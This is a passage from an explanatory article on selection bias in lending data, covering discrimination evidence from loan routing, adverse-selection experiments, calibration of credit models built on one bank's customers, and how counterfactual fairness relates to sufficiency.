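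Applicants also respond to how a lender screens. *Screening with Price and Data* models a credit market in which borrowers and lenders find each other before the lender receives an imperfect signal of the borrower's type. In simulations fitted to one fintech lender's figures, better data could raise the default rate because the lender then found it worthwhile to serve a weaker pool of applicants. This result comes from a model, not from observing real borrowers, but it gives a reason to expect lenders with different screening tools to attract different people.

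### Approval when borrowers cannot choose the lender

To isolate what banks do, a researcher needs applicants who did not choose their bank. Howell and colleagues found them at Lendio, an online marketplace that forwarded applications for the program to about 300 lenders. Applicants neither chose the lender nor knew which one would receive their forms, and the assignment was close to random given the loan size, the location and each lender's capacity. The table shows the difference in outcomes, in percentage points, between Black-owned firms and similar firms. It covers about 237,000 applications, each sent either only to fintechs or only to conventional lenders. The last row covers the applications in the conventional group that were sent only to small banks.

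| Where Lendio sent the application | Chance of a loan from that lender | Chance of getting no loan anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fintechs only | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Conventional lenders only | −3.9 | +5.8 |
| Small banks only | −5.6 | +6.8 |

Because the routing took away the firms' choice of lender, the gap at conventional lenders must come largely from how those lenders handled completed applications. Lenders also cannot offer the usual defence that they were avoiding defaults, because the loans were guaranteed. Handling seems to have mattered at some smaller banks too, where the share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, when the banks handed their processing to an outside software provider during the program. But Howell and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to refusals, because their data cannot rule out that differences in where firms applied also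 contributed.

In ordinary lending, a bank that approved people strictly by a score would be selecting on predictors, because everything that affected its decision would be in the data. The South African lender used a central credit score, but its loan officers could also turn people away for reasons such as suspected fraud or employment they could not confirm. If an officer's suspicions are well founded but not recorded in the data, approved borrowers will repay more often than other people with the same recorded predictors.

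### Who accepts an offer, and what its terms do afterwards

Economists have used loan offers with randomly varied terms to test for unseen traits in borrowers. Ausubel studied an unnamed card issuer's mailings, which offered different interest rates. According to Al-Najjar and colleagues, people who responded to higher rates had significantly worse risk profiles than people who responded to lower ones, and they fell behind and went bankrupt more often over the next 27 months.

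The worse risk profiles are good evidence of selection on predictors, since they come from credit files that predate the card. The later defaults are harder to interpret, because people who accepted a high rate then had to pay it, and higher payments can push a borrower into default. Worse terms may also weaken the incentive to repay.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu (2010), in *The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market*, analysed several large randomized mailings of preapproved cards. People who accepted inferior offers again had riskier observed characteristics than those who accepted better ones. They were also significantly more likely to default, even after Agarwal and colleagues controlled for observed risk, demographic traits and later economic shocks. This is closer to evidence of unseen traits, because a model with the same information would have underestimated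 these people's risk. But they also had worse card terms, which could have caused some of the extra defaults.

Karlan and Zinman designed their South African experiment to separate the two explanations. Each letter offered a randomly chosen interest rate between 3.25% a month and the client's usual rate. Clients used that rate to decide whether to apply. After a loan officer had approved the application and the client had chosen the loan, a computer revealed the contract rate, which for 41% of clients was lower than the rate in the letter.

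Some clients with a low contract rate had applied because the letter offered a low rate, while others had been willing to pay a high rate and were then given a lower one. Both groups owed money on the same terms, so any difference in repayment had to come from who had applied. To find the effect of the terms, Karlan and Zinman compared clients who had all responded to a high rate but had received different contract rates. They also told a random 47% of clients that the low rate would apply to further loans for a year if they repaid on time.

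That promise cut default by 13% to 21%, clear evidence that terms change behaviour. The evidence of selection was weaker. Each extra percentage point in the monthly rate offered was associated with a 0.7-point rise in the share of accounts in collection, which averaged 12%. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true effect could be between a slight fall and a rise of about 1.7 points. The other measures of default also rose with the offered rate, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

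Unseen traits may still matter despite this result. The clients had all borrowed from the lender before and repaid well, so the lender already knew a good deal about them, and Karlan and Zinman expected more hidden risk among new customers. The lender tried to recruit new customers by writing to 3,000 people from a purchased list, and one of them borrowed. The experiment could also miss two kinds of selection that offset each other, if a high rate attracted some people with riskier prospects and others who intended to work harder at repaying.

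Two other studies reach different conclusions about selection. *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?* reports two field experiments in which some borrowers learned that a public credit registry would record how they repaid. The warning reduced default by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points, and the effect was about the same whether borrowers heard it before or after taking the loan. So it seems to have changed how borrowers behaved rather than who borrowed. *Adverse Selection on Maturity* found signs of private information in online consumer loans. When a longer loan became available, fewer people took the shorter one, and those who still took it defaulted less. The people who switched apparently had doubts about their future ability to repay that the lender could not see.

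There is therefore evidence that unseen traits matter at this step, but it is stronger for credit cards and the choice of loan length than for the South African loans. It is also more about which terms people accept than which bank they choose. None of these experiments sent the same people offers from competing banks.

People's forecasts of their own behaviour may be one such trait. According to *Do Consumers Choose the Right Credit Contracts?*, Ausubel also concluded that people respond too strongly to low introductory rates, possibly because they underestimate how much they will borrow once the rate goes up. A bank that advertises such rates may attract customers who are unusually optimistic about their future debts, a trait that credit files don't record.

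Prices can also drive away people whom a bank wants to keep. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* studied the CARD Act, a 2009 American law that limited how card issuers could raise rates on existing customers. Afterwards, prices followed individual risk less closely. They fell for high-risk customers, but rose above what more than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers were willing to pay. Some of the information that had shaped prices before the law was known only to the issuer, such as what it had learned from a customer's use of the card. The issuer's own model can use this information as a predictor, but another bank that buys the model cannot see it for customers it has never dealt with.

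## When does a model built on one bank's customers stay calibrated for other people?

A model built on an unrepresentative set of customers can still be calibrated for everyone else. This holds if a person's chance of entering the data depends only on their protected class and the predictors, and if the model uses both and fits the customers well.

The proof takes two lines. Under selection on predictors, people with the same class and record are equally likely to become customers whether or not they would repay, so P(S=1 | X, A, Y) = P(S=1 | X, A). Bayes' rule then gives:

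P(Y=1 | X, A, S=1) = P(Y=1 | X, A) × P(S=1 | X, A, Y=1) / P(S=1 | X, A)

= P(Y=1 | X, A)

Suppose 1,000 people share a class and a record, and 900 of them would repay. If a bank attracts a fifth of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters, 180 of its 200 customers repay, so the repayment rate is 90% among both customers and non-customers. The model stays calibrated for non-customers because everyone with a score of 0.90 has a class and record for which the repayment rate is 90%, and any mixture of these people also repays at 90%. Anthis and Veitch link calibration to counterfactual fairness under this kind of selection.

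Past discrimination in loan approvals does not necessarily bias the repayment probabilities a model learns. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) considers a lender whose automated system approved loans using recorded traits and protected class. The approved loans are enough to learn P(Y | X, A), the probability of repayment given those traits and class, but not P(X, A), the make-up of the applicant pool. The lender therefore cannot use data on its borrowers alone to compare approval or error rates between protected groups across all applicants, and a model adjusted to equalise those rates among borrowers may not equalise them among applicants.

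Pfohl and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not carry over either. A correct score of 0.95 has an average squared error of 0.0475, while a correct score of 0.60 has an average squared error of 0.24. If a larger share of the target population than of the bank's customers scores 0.60 rather than 0.95, the model will look less accurate there, even though every probability is right.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that if the causal graph leaves a path open between selection (S) and repayment (Y) once the predictors (X) are known, no method can recover P(Y | X) from the selected data alone, however much of it there is. Recovering it requires outside data or further assumptions.

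The condition is also hard to check. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) note in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that developers rarely observe how people came to be in their data. Their example is a sepsis-prediction model that hospitals across the United States adopted. Its developer had used data from only three healthcare systems, and critics later found that it predicted poorly elsewhere. A bank is in a slightly better position because it knows its own approval rules, but it doesn't know why other people never applied.

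### Group-blind models and the bank's mix of groups

The proof does not cover group-blind models unless class adds nothing to the predictors. A group-blind model that fits the customers well learns an average of the groups' repayment rates, weighted by each group's share of the customers with that record:

P(Y=1 | X, S=1) = Σ P(Y=1 | X, A=a) × P(A=a | X, S=1), summed over the groups a

Suppose that in one income band, group 0 repays at 95% and group 1 at 85%. If 90% of the bank's customers in that band belong to group 0, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.94. In a target population split evenly between the groups, the true rate is 0.90. The table shows how the errors (score minus true rate, in percentage points) depend on the customer base.

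| Group 0's share of customers in the band | Score | Error for group 0 | Error for group 1 | Error for an evenly split population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.94 | −1 | +9 | +4 |
| 50% | 0.90 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.86 | −9 | +1 | −4 |

Each group's error is the ten-point gap multiplied by the other group's share of the customers, so the error is larger for the group that is rarer in the bank's data. The error for the whole population is the gap multiplied by the difference between group 0's share of the customers and its share of the population, here 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. Only the mix within the income band matters, so a bank with very few customers from group 1 overall could still score this band at 0.90 if those few are concentrated in it.

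These errors cost money. A lender that prices a one-year loan to break even at a repayment probability of 0.94, and recovers nothing from defaulters, charges 6.4% interest. It then loses 9.6% on group 1 and makes 1.1% on group 0. An ordinary calibration check would not show the problem, since 94% of the bank's customers in the band do repay. The bank could find it by checking each group separately, provided it knows its customers' groups, because the predictions are already off by one point for customers in group 0 and nine points for those in group 1.

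A group-blind model avoids the problem when knowing a person's group would add nothing to the predictors, or when the predictors almost reveal the group, because the model's average across groups then depends almost entirely on that one group. How often either condition holds depends on the task. In California census records, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but improved predictions of income only slightly. Coots and colleagues therefore find some miscalibration in blind lending models unsurprising, and do not treat it as proof that a lender was careless.

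Removing the remaining clues to a person's group can widen the calibration gap between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained to hide group membership, using five datasets that include Taiwanese credit records. When outcome rates shifted after training, the models that hid group membership had a wider calibration gap than the ordinary models in all five datasets.

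Outside data can correct part of the bias. Bareinboim and colleagues show that one can combine repayment rates from selected data with the mix of groups from an unselected source, such as a census. In the example, the bank would estimate repayment rates of 95% and 85% from its customers and weight them equally, which gives the correct average of 90%. The score would then be calibrated for the evenly split population but still off by five points for each group.

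### Traits that the model lacks

The next failure affects models whether or not they use protected class. Suppose that half of 1,000 people with the same class and record have savings, which the model has no data on. Savers repay at 96% and the others at 84%, so 900 of the 1,000 would repay. The bank attracts 30% of the savers and 10% of the others, which gives it 150 savers and 50 others. Of these 200 customers, 186 repay, so a model built on them gives everyone with this class and record a score of 0.93, although the repayment rate for all 1,000 people is 0.90.

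Suppose these people all belong to group 0. Group 1 is identical except that the bank attracts its savers and non-savers equally, so group 1 gets a correct score of 0.90. A model that uses protected class would learn a three-point difference between the groups that exists only among the bank's customers. A calibration check on those customers would not reveal a problem, even by group, because customers in group 0 repay at 93% and those in group 1 at 90%.

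An unrecorded trait is less of a concern if it affects repayment only through the predictors. A loan officer might favour applicants who seem well organised. If being organised helps people repay only because it leads to lower debts, and the model uses debt as a predictor, then P(Y | X, A) is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants. If organised people also repay more often than others with the same debts, Goel and colleagues show that data on approved loans are not enough to recover P(Y | X, A) for all applicants.

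Routine business can lead a bank to select borrowers by traits that the model doesn't include. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who override a good score because an applicant has a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, when the model has no record of such judgments. They also mention predictors that a lender can no longer use because of a privacy rule or a change of data supplier. Losing such a predictor turns selection on predictors into selection on unseen traits, because the bank chose its past borrowers partly by a trait that the new model lacks.

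In a subtler case, no single missing trait affects both repayment and the choice of bank. Suppose half of a population has had debt counselling and half has relatives who help with bills, and the two are unrelated. Either one is enough to keep a person's card balance low. Among people with low balances, those with family help repay at 95% and the rest at 80%, while counselling has no further effect. Of every 100 people in the population, 75 have low balances and 50 of those have family help, so people with low balances repay at 90% overall.

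Now suppose the bank finds its customers through counselling agencies. Only half of counselled people have family help, so its customers with low balances repay at 87.5%. People with low balances who never had counselling all have family help, and they repay at 95%. Counselling affects who becomes a customer and family help affects repayment, but looking only at people with low balances links counselling to family help. Adding family help to the model would fix the score. Adding counselling would also fix it, but only if the bank had some customers who never had counselling. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) therefore advises including every variable that drives selection, even one with no direct effect on the outcome.

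### The wrong kind of model, or too few similar customers

The models discussed so far fit the bank's customers perfectly. Real models have a limited form, so they have to fit some customers less closely in order to fit others better. Which customers they fit well depends on how the customers are distributed across the model's inputs.

Suppose repayment depends only on whether debts are low, medium or high, and the bank fits a straight line through the three levels by least squares. Of its customers, 45% have low debts, 45% medium and 10% high. In the target population, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%.

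| Debts | True repayment rate | Line fitted to customers | Line fitted to target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| High | 80% | 86% | 81% |

The true rates at each debt level are the same in both populations, but the best-fitting straight line differs. The line fitted to customers is nearly six points too high for people with high debts, because the bank has few such customers and errors on them have little effect on the fit. Across the target population, it is 2.3 points too high on average. A model with a separate rate for each debt level would be right in both populations. If the bank keeps the straight line, reweighting the customers to resemble the target population would help.

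Researchers have disagreed about how much selection on predictors matters. Zadrozny argued that it does not affect some methods, including logistic regression, a standard formula that turns predictors into a probability. In an experiment with census records, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. This skew caused extra errors in logistic regression, but fewer as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which treats predictors as unrelated among people with the same outcome, made more errors as the skewed sample grew. The experiment counted wrong yes-or-no predictions of income, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration.

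Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, replied in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias* that no method is immune to this bias in general. Logistic regression is safe if the true relationship has the logistic form and unsafe otherwise, and nobody knows the true relationship in real mortgage data. Later theory supports this. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) cites work by Shimodaira showing that a model of the wrong form learns the best approximation for the training data, which can be far from the best one for the target population. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) adds that an over-constrained model may fit well in only some regions of the data.

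*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves, for a large class of problems, that ordinary fitting to the original data alone predicts about as well in the target population as any method could, provided the model's form is correct. This holds even when some kinds of people are much rarer in the training data than in the target population. But a bank with few customers of some kind has little evidence that its model's form is correct for them.

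Having few similar customers also makes estimates noisier. If the bank has none, the estimate depends entirely on the model's form. For example, if the bank in the table had no customers with high debts, a line through the other two rates would predict a 92% repayment rate for people with high debts, and a model that treats high debts like medium ones would predict 94%. Both models fit the bank's customers perfectly, but both predictions are far above the true rate of 80%.

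### When repayment itself affects who is in the data

Sometimes the outcome directly affects whether a loan appears in the records. A bank might sell its bad debts to a collection agency and delete the files, for example. Kozodoi and colleagues mention early repayment, which cuts short the lender's record of a loan. The effect is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of people who repay for each one who defaults:

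odds in the data = true odds × P(S=1 | Y=1) / P(S=1 | Y=0)

If repaid loans are twice as likely as defaulted ones to stay in the records, the recorded odds of repayment are double the true odds. For people who repay 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 18, giving a recorded repayment rate of 94.7%. For people who repay 60% of the time, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, giving a recorded rate of 75%. A score fitted to these records is about five points too high for the first group and 15 points too high for the second, although it still ranks them correctly.

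The bank cannot tell from its own files whether repaid loans are overrepresented in them. A recorded repayment rate of 94.7% could come from a true rate of 90% with repaid loans twice as likely to stay in the records, or from a true rate of 94.7% with no such selection. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models to prove that when selection depends on the outcome, the true rates cannot be recovered without further information. If the bank knew that repaid loans were twice as likely to be kept, perhaps from a count of deleted files, it could halve the recorded odds of repayment and recover the true rates.

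Borrowers' private knowledge has a similar but weaker effect, because people foresee only part of what will happen to them. The effect can go in either direction, because people who expect trouble may avoid borrowing or be especially keen to borrow. If future defaulters were twice as likely as future repayers to take a loan, a true repayment rate of 90% would appear as 82% among borrowers, and the score would be too low for everyone else.

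### The selection identity

Somani and colleagues derived an identity that covers all of these cases. Let the error be Y − f, the outcome minus the score, so that a positive average means people repay more often than their scores imply. This is the opposite sign from the table of groups above. For people in score bin b:

average error among the selected = average error among everyone + Cov(error, S | b) / P(S=1 | b)

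The derivation starts by multiplying each person's error by S, which leaves the errors of the selected unchanged and sets all others to zero. The average of this product over the bin is the selection rate times the average error among the selected. Subtracting the selection rate times everyone's average error gives, by definition, the covariance between S and the error. Dividing that covariance by the selection rate gives the average error among the selected minus everyone's average error.

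Suppose 1,000 people each have a score of 0.90, and 900 of them repay. A bank selects 200 of the 1,000, and 190 of those repay, 10 more than the score predicted. The covariance between selection and repayment is then 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. Dividing this by the selection rate of 0.2 gives 0.05, which is the gap between the customers' 95% repayment rate and their score of 0.90.

A model built on the bank's customers has the same problem in reverse. It would give all 1,000 people a score of 0.95, which has zero average error among the 200 customers. The covariance term is still 0.05, so the average error among all 1,000 people is −0.05, meaning the score is five percentage points too high. Under selection on predictors, a well-fitted model that uses both X and A has a covariance of zero because its errors are unrelated to who became a customer.

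Somani and colleagues also split the average error among the selected, across all bins, into three parts:

Σ p_b e_b + Σ (p′_b − p_b) e_b + Σ p′_b (e′_b − e_b)

p_b is bin b's share of everyone and e_b is the average error in that bin, while p′_b and e′_b are the same quantities for the selected people. The first sum is the inherited error, which existed before selection. The second is the composition shift, which arises when selection changes the shares of bins that already had different errors. The third is the residual shift, which arises when the selected people in a bin differ from others with the same score.

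For example, suppose half of a population scores 0.95 and repays at 95%, while the other half scores 0.70 and repays at 66%. The inherited error is −2 points. If 80% of a bank's customers come from the higher-scoring bin, the composition shift is +1.2 points. If the bank's customers in that bin repay at 97%, the residual shift is +1.6 points. The total error is +0.8 points, although the scores are two points too low in the higher bin and four points too high in the lower one.

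Somani and colleagues mainly used data from advertising, not lending. Their score predicts whether an advertisement is relevant to a search, and a later filter removes some candidate advertisements before an auction. Expected calibration error rose from under two percentage points before the filter to about eight after it, although the model did not change. The average error after the filter was −7.3 points in one region and −7.8 in another. The residual shift contributed −7.5 and −7.0 points, respectively.

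They then simulated selection on two public datasets. In the first, from advertising, selection changed the average error by less than one point when the selector used the same information as the score. When the selector had information that the score lacked, selection changed the average error by about seven points, up or down depending on whom the selector favoured. In the second, from video recommendations, withholding information from the score made little difference, so a selector's extra information does not always produce a large error.

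The same mathematics applies to loans, but the size of the effect may differ. Somani and colleagues could measure the errors on both sides of the filter because people can judge the relevance of an advertisement that the filter removed. But nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan that the bank never made, so the bank usually cannot calculate the covariance.

### Which kinds of selection preserve which criterion

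Under selection, a model can satisfy one of calibration within groups and sufficiency but not the other. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when each property still holds in the full population, assuming the model predicts as well as its inputs allow among the selected people. The table summarizes their results. "Both" means that the model is guaranteed to satisfy both properties in the full population, and "neither" means that it may fail both.

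| Entry into the data depends on | Model uses X and A | Model uses X only, and A adds nothing | Model uses X only, and A still matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A or both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Y only | Sufficiency only | Sufficiency only | Neither |
| Y together with X or A | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The middle row follows from the odds formula. If selection doubles everyone's odds, a score of 0.947 means a true rate of 90% in every group, so equal scores still mean equal risk. The scores are all too high, but a lender with outside information could correct them without knowing anyone's group. If selection changes the odds by different factors in different groups, the same score stands for different risks and this correction fails.

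Pfohl and colleagues checked some of these results in a simulation with one predictor and two groups. In group 0, the chance of a positive outcome rose with the predictor, and in group 1 it fell, so group membership mattered a great deal. They trained models on 50,000 selected cases and tested them on 20,000 cases from the full population. Three selection rules produced the training data:

- The first depended on X and favoured people with middling values.
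- The second selected 80% of positive outcomes and 40% of negative ones.
- The third selected 80% of negative outcomes in both groups, but only 50% of positive outcomes in group 0 and 25% in group 1.

The calibration curves matched the theory. Sufficiency can fail badly under the third rule, which multiplies the odds by 0.625 in group 0 and by about 0.31 in group 1. A well-fitted model's score of 0.385 then corresponds to a true rate of 50% in group 0 and 67% in group 1. Adding protected class to the model does not help, because the model has already correctly learnt each group's rate in the distorted data.

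The simulation confirms the algebra under extreme conditions, and its numbers can't be used to estimate the size of errors in lending. The formula for its first rule also selects nobody whose predictor value is more than 2.5 units from zero, which excludes about 31% of group 0 from the training data. The models had to extrapolate for those people.

### Changed times and different loan terms

A model can also fail on new people for reasons unrelated to how the old ones entered the data. Fan and colleagues distinguish selection, in which the sample is skewed but the relationship between predictors and outcome stays fixed, from drift, in which the relationship itself changes. In a recession, for example, drift occurs when people with the same class and record repay less often than before, including people exactly like the bank's existing customers. Even a model trained on a random sample of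 the whole population from before the recession would now give scores that are too high.

Loan terms are a third possible cause, because the amount, length and instalments a lender chooses affect whether people repay. Goel and colleagues assume that the lender's decision does not change a person's chance of repaying, so their results do not account for this effect. In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues point out that loan terms still influence a model that leaves them out, because the repayments it learns from reflect those terms.

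Suppose people with a given record repay at 95% when the instalments are low and at 85% when they are high. A model trained on data from a bank that gave low instalments to 80% of them would give them a score of 0.93. If another lender used that score but set high instalments for everyone, the score would be eight percentage points too high, even for the same borrowers. The arithmetic resembles the group-mix example, with loan terms in place of groups, but the lender can change the terms.

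Majumdar and colleagues estimated the effect of loan terms in two datasets by modelling what would have happened if men had received the terms they would have had as women. They estimated that 12.3% of the men who defaulted in the German data would have repaid, compared with 2.5% in data from the lender Home Credit. A smaller share of the men who repaid would have defaulted, about 1% in the German data. These estimates assume that no unrecorded trait affects both the terms and repayment. Lenders often set terms using information that public datasets lack, so the true effects could be quite different.

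To separate the causes, an analyst has to compare people who borrowed at the same time and on the same terms. Somani and colleagues warn that changes over time, or in how people record outcomes, can look like selection. Suppose that when a bank built its model, people who scored 0.95 repaid at 95%. Two years later, another lender uses the model, and its borrowers with that score repay at 88%. If the first bank's new customers with the same score now repay at 90%, changed conditions probably explain five of the seven points. The other two could come from selection or from the second lender's terms, and the analyst could tell which only by comparing borrowers on matching terms.

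## Why does selection on predictors link counterfactual fairness to calibration?

Under selection on predictors, a well-fitted model that uses both protected class and record stays calibrated for people outside the bank's customer base. Anthis and Veitch argue that we can then also use calibration to tell whether people's scores would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group, which nobody can observe directly. The argument works for the most accurate counterfactually fair score, but not for every score. It also assumes that protected class has no effect on repayment, which is doubtful wherever class affects income or wealth.

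### A score that would not have changed

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that class does not affect left as it was. Let X(a) be the record a person would have as a member of group a. A score is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every pair of groups a and a′:

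f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

Anthis and Veitch use this version. The original version also covers scores with a random element and requires the actual and hypothetical scores to have the same distribution, given the person's class and record. To calculate the hypothetical score, an analyst needs a causal model. The analyst infers the background factors behind the person's actual record, changes the person's class in the model, and works out what record and score the same factors would then have produced.

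Changing only the class entry on an application form never changes a group-blind model's score, because the model doesn't use that entry. This doesn't establish counterfactual fairness, because the score can still change if belonging to another group would have changed the applicant's record.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car's colour will overcharge them. This group-blind model passes the form test but is not counterfactually fair. If the preference for red equals aggressiveness plus a fixed amount for members of that race, an insurer that knows a driver's race can subtract that amount to recover the driver's aggressiveness. A model that uses race in this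 way is counterfactually fair, although it fails the form test.

The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to use only information that class does not affect. But nobody can observe the record that a person would have had in another group, so an auditor cannot directly check whether a model is counterfactually fair. Anthis and Veitch think the standard is still worth pursuing because it matches common intuitions and the "but-for" test, in which American courts consider whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's race or sex. They therefore looked for situations in which counterfactual fairness coincides with a criterion that auditors can measure.

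### The graph for the bank

In their bank example, Anthis and Veitch divide a person's record into two parts. The unaffected record, R, is the part that class does not affect. The rest is irrelevant traits, Z, which class affects but which do not affect repayment. An example might be the language in which someone fills in the application.

The causal graph has four arrows. Class affects the irrelevant traits (A → Z) and whether someone is in the bank's data (A → S). The unaffected record also affects whether someone is in the data (R → S), and it is the only cause of repayment (R → Y). The only path between class and repayment is therefore A → S ← R → Y. This path is blocked in the whole population, where the groups repay at the same rate, but open among customers. This is why, in the earlier example, two groups that both repay at 90% overall repay at 95% and 90% among customers.

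The graph depends on an assumption that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, named "purely spurious" association. They divided the predictors into three parts, including one that class affects and that in turn affects the outcome. An association is purely spurious if this part plays no role, so that the rest of the record adds nothing to a prediction based on R and A:

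P(Y=1 | X, A) = P(Y=1 | R, A)

The formula alone would still allow class to affect repayment directly, but the bank's graph rules this out because it has no arrow from A to Y. Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing causes both class and the record, or both class and repayment.

Their other main assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because separate effects happen to cancel out. For example, it rules out a case where class raises people's savings through one route and lowers them by exactly the same amount through another. The data would then show no link between class and savings, although the graph contains two.

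### From the graph to calibration

Anthis and Veitch's first theorem concerns accuracy. Take the counterfactually fair score that predicts repayment best among the bank's customers. If the link between class and repayment comes from selection on predictors, this score is also the most accurate possible score in the population without selection. The proof has four steps:

1. A counterfactually fair score can depend only on R, because the rest of the record may change with class.
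2. The most accurate score of this kind is P(Y=1 | R, S=1), the repayment rate among customers with the same R.
3. Once R is known, being a customer gives no further information about repayment, so this rate equals P(Y=1 | R).
4. In the population without selection, class and the irrelevant traits also add nothing once R is known, so no score can beat P(Y=1 | R).

The lender then loses no accuracy in the target population by using a fair model. The theorem also covers selection that depends on repayment itself, but unlike with selection on predictors, the overall repayment rate must then be the same in the data as in the target population.

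The second theorem connects counterfactual fairness to criteria that an auditor can measure. Its third part concerns calibration, by which Anthis and Veitch mean sufficiency, as does *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). According to the theorem, the two standards are equivalent if and only if every path between class and repayment either runs through R and is open, or is blocked by some variable other than R. The bank's graph meets this condition, because its one path is open among customers and runs through R. Conditioning on R blocks the path:

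P(Y=1 | R, A, S=1) = P(Y=1 | R, S=1)

A counterfactually fair score depends only on R, so Anthis and Veitch put the score in R's place:

P(Y=1 | f, A, S=1) = P(Y=1 | f, S=1)

This condition is sufficiency among the bank's customers. Even if the equivalence were exact, a score could satisfy sufficiency and still be too high for everyone.

A corollary applies the theorem to three ways data can be misleading. Under selection on predictors, a score is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies sufficiency. Under measurement error, where class affects whether the records show a default but not whether one happened, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. Under selection on label, where class and repayment themselves determine who enters the data, it is equivalent to equalized odds.

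### A near-tie in the experiment

Anthis and Veitch tested the theory on the Adult dataset, census income records that Liu and colleagues also used. They invented a protected class, put half of the people in each group, and gave members of A=1 an 80% chance of having their race changed to "Other". An invented class cannot affect anyone's income, so the association was purely spurious. They then biased the training data in each of the three ways.

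They trained a naive model on both X and A, and a group-blind model on X alone. To make a counterfactually fair model, they averaged the naive model's predictions for each person as a member of A=0 and as a member of A=1, weighting each prediction by that group's share of the target population. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the unbiased target population for each of these models and for a model trained on that population.

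| Bias in the training data | Naive | Group-blind | Counterfactually fair | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.8031 | 0.8114 | 0.8204 | 0.8674 |
| Selection on label | 0.8566 | 0.8652 | 0.8663 | 0.8655 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.8700 | 0.8698 | 0.8699 | 0.8680 |

Under selection on predictors, the fair model's calibration differed between the groups by only 0.0040. The model's differences in demographic parity (0.1428) and equalized odds (0.0789) were much larger, as the theory predicts.

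The theory explains why the naive model was as accurate as the fair one. The naive model estimates repayment from X and A, but once R is known, neither class nor the irrelevant traits help predict repayment. Its predictions for a person are almost the same whether A=0 or A=1, so averaging them changes little. An ordinary well-fitted model is already counterfactually fair here, and a lender gains no accuracy by imposing the standard. Under measurement error, by contrast, the biased data led the naive model to use class, and averaging raised its accuracy by 1.7 points.

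The model trained on the target population did slightly worse than the other three under selection on predictors. It had the most suitable data, so differences of 0.002 are probably noise. The experiment is a reasonable check of the algebra, but it can't show how often real loan data fit the graph.

### Fair scores that fail sufficiency, and unfair ones that pass

The weak step in the argument is substituting the score for R. Suppose a bank's customers each have one of two records, with repayment rates of 60% and 70%, and class affects neither. The bank uses a coarse score that gives everyone 0.65. This score is counterfactually fair, since nobody's score would change with their class. But selection has given the groups different mixes of the two records, so they repay at different rates despite having the same score.

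| | Share with the 60% record | Share with the 70% record | Repayment rate in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |

People with the same score repay at rates that differ by six points between the two groups, so sufficiency fails. Knowing someone's bin does not tell us their exact record, so the path from class to repayment stays open. Faithfulness does not help with this unexpected dependence, because it only rules out unexpected independence.

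Replacing R with a score calculated from it is harmless for the other two criteria. If R is unrelated to class, so is any score calculated from R, and the same holds among people with the same repayment outcome. Sufficiency may not carry over, because it compares people with the same R, and people with the same coarser score can have different values of R.

Anthis and Veitch's result would hold in this direction if the score kept everything in R that matters for repayment. However, they state the theorem for yes-or-no classifiers, and an approval decision has only two values, so it can lose much of that information. The earlier cut-off example, where approved applicants repaid at 92% in one group and 80% in the other, has the same problem.

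The equivalence can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the bank gives the two records separate scores of 0.60 and 0.70, but adds 0.01 for people who apply in the majority language. The possible scores are then 0.60, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.71. Each score belongs to only one record, so people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, and sufficiency holds. But class affects which language people use, so some people would have had a different score in the other group, which violates counterfactual fairness.

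A more harmful version is also calibrated within groups. Suppose only members of group 1 apply in the minority language, and half of those applicants have the better record and half the worse. The bank ignores their records and gives them all 0.65, while everyone else gets 0.60 or 0.70. Each score matches the repayment rate in both groups. Yet minority-language applicants with the better record score five percentage points lower because of a trait that comes from their class.

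Faithfulness excludes both of these scores, since the graph does not imply that class and repayment are independent among people with the same score. With only two records, a bonus of almost any size leaves sufficiency intact, because only a bonus of exactly ten points would give people with different records the same score. So researchers' usual defense of faithfulness, that exact cancellation is rare, does not apply to the one-point bonus. The assumption is easier to accept when there are many records and people with different records often share a score.

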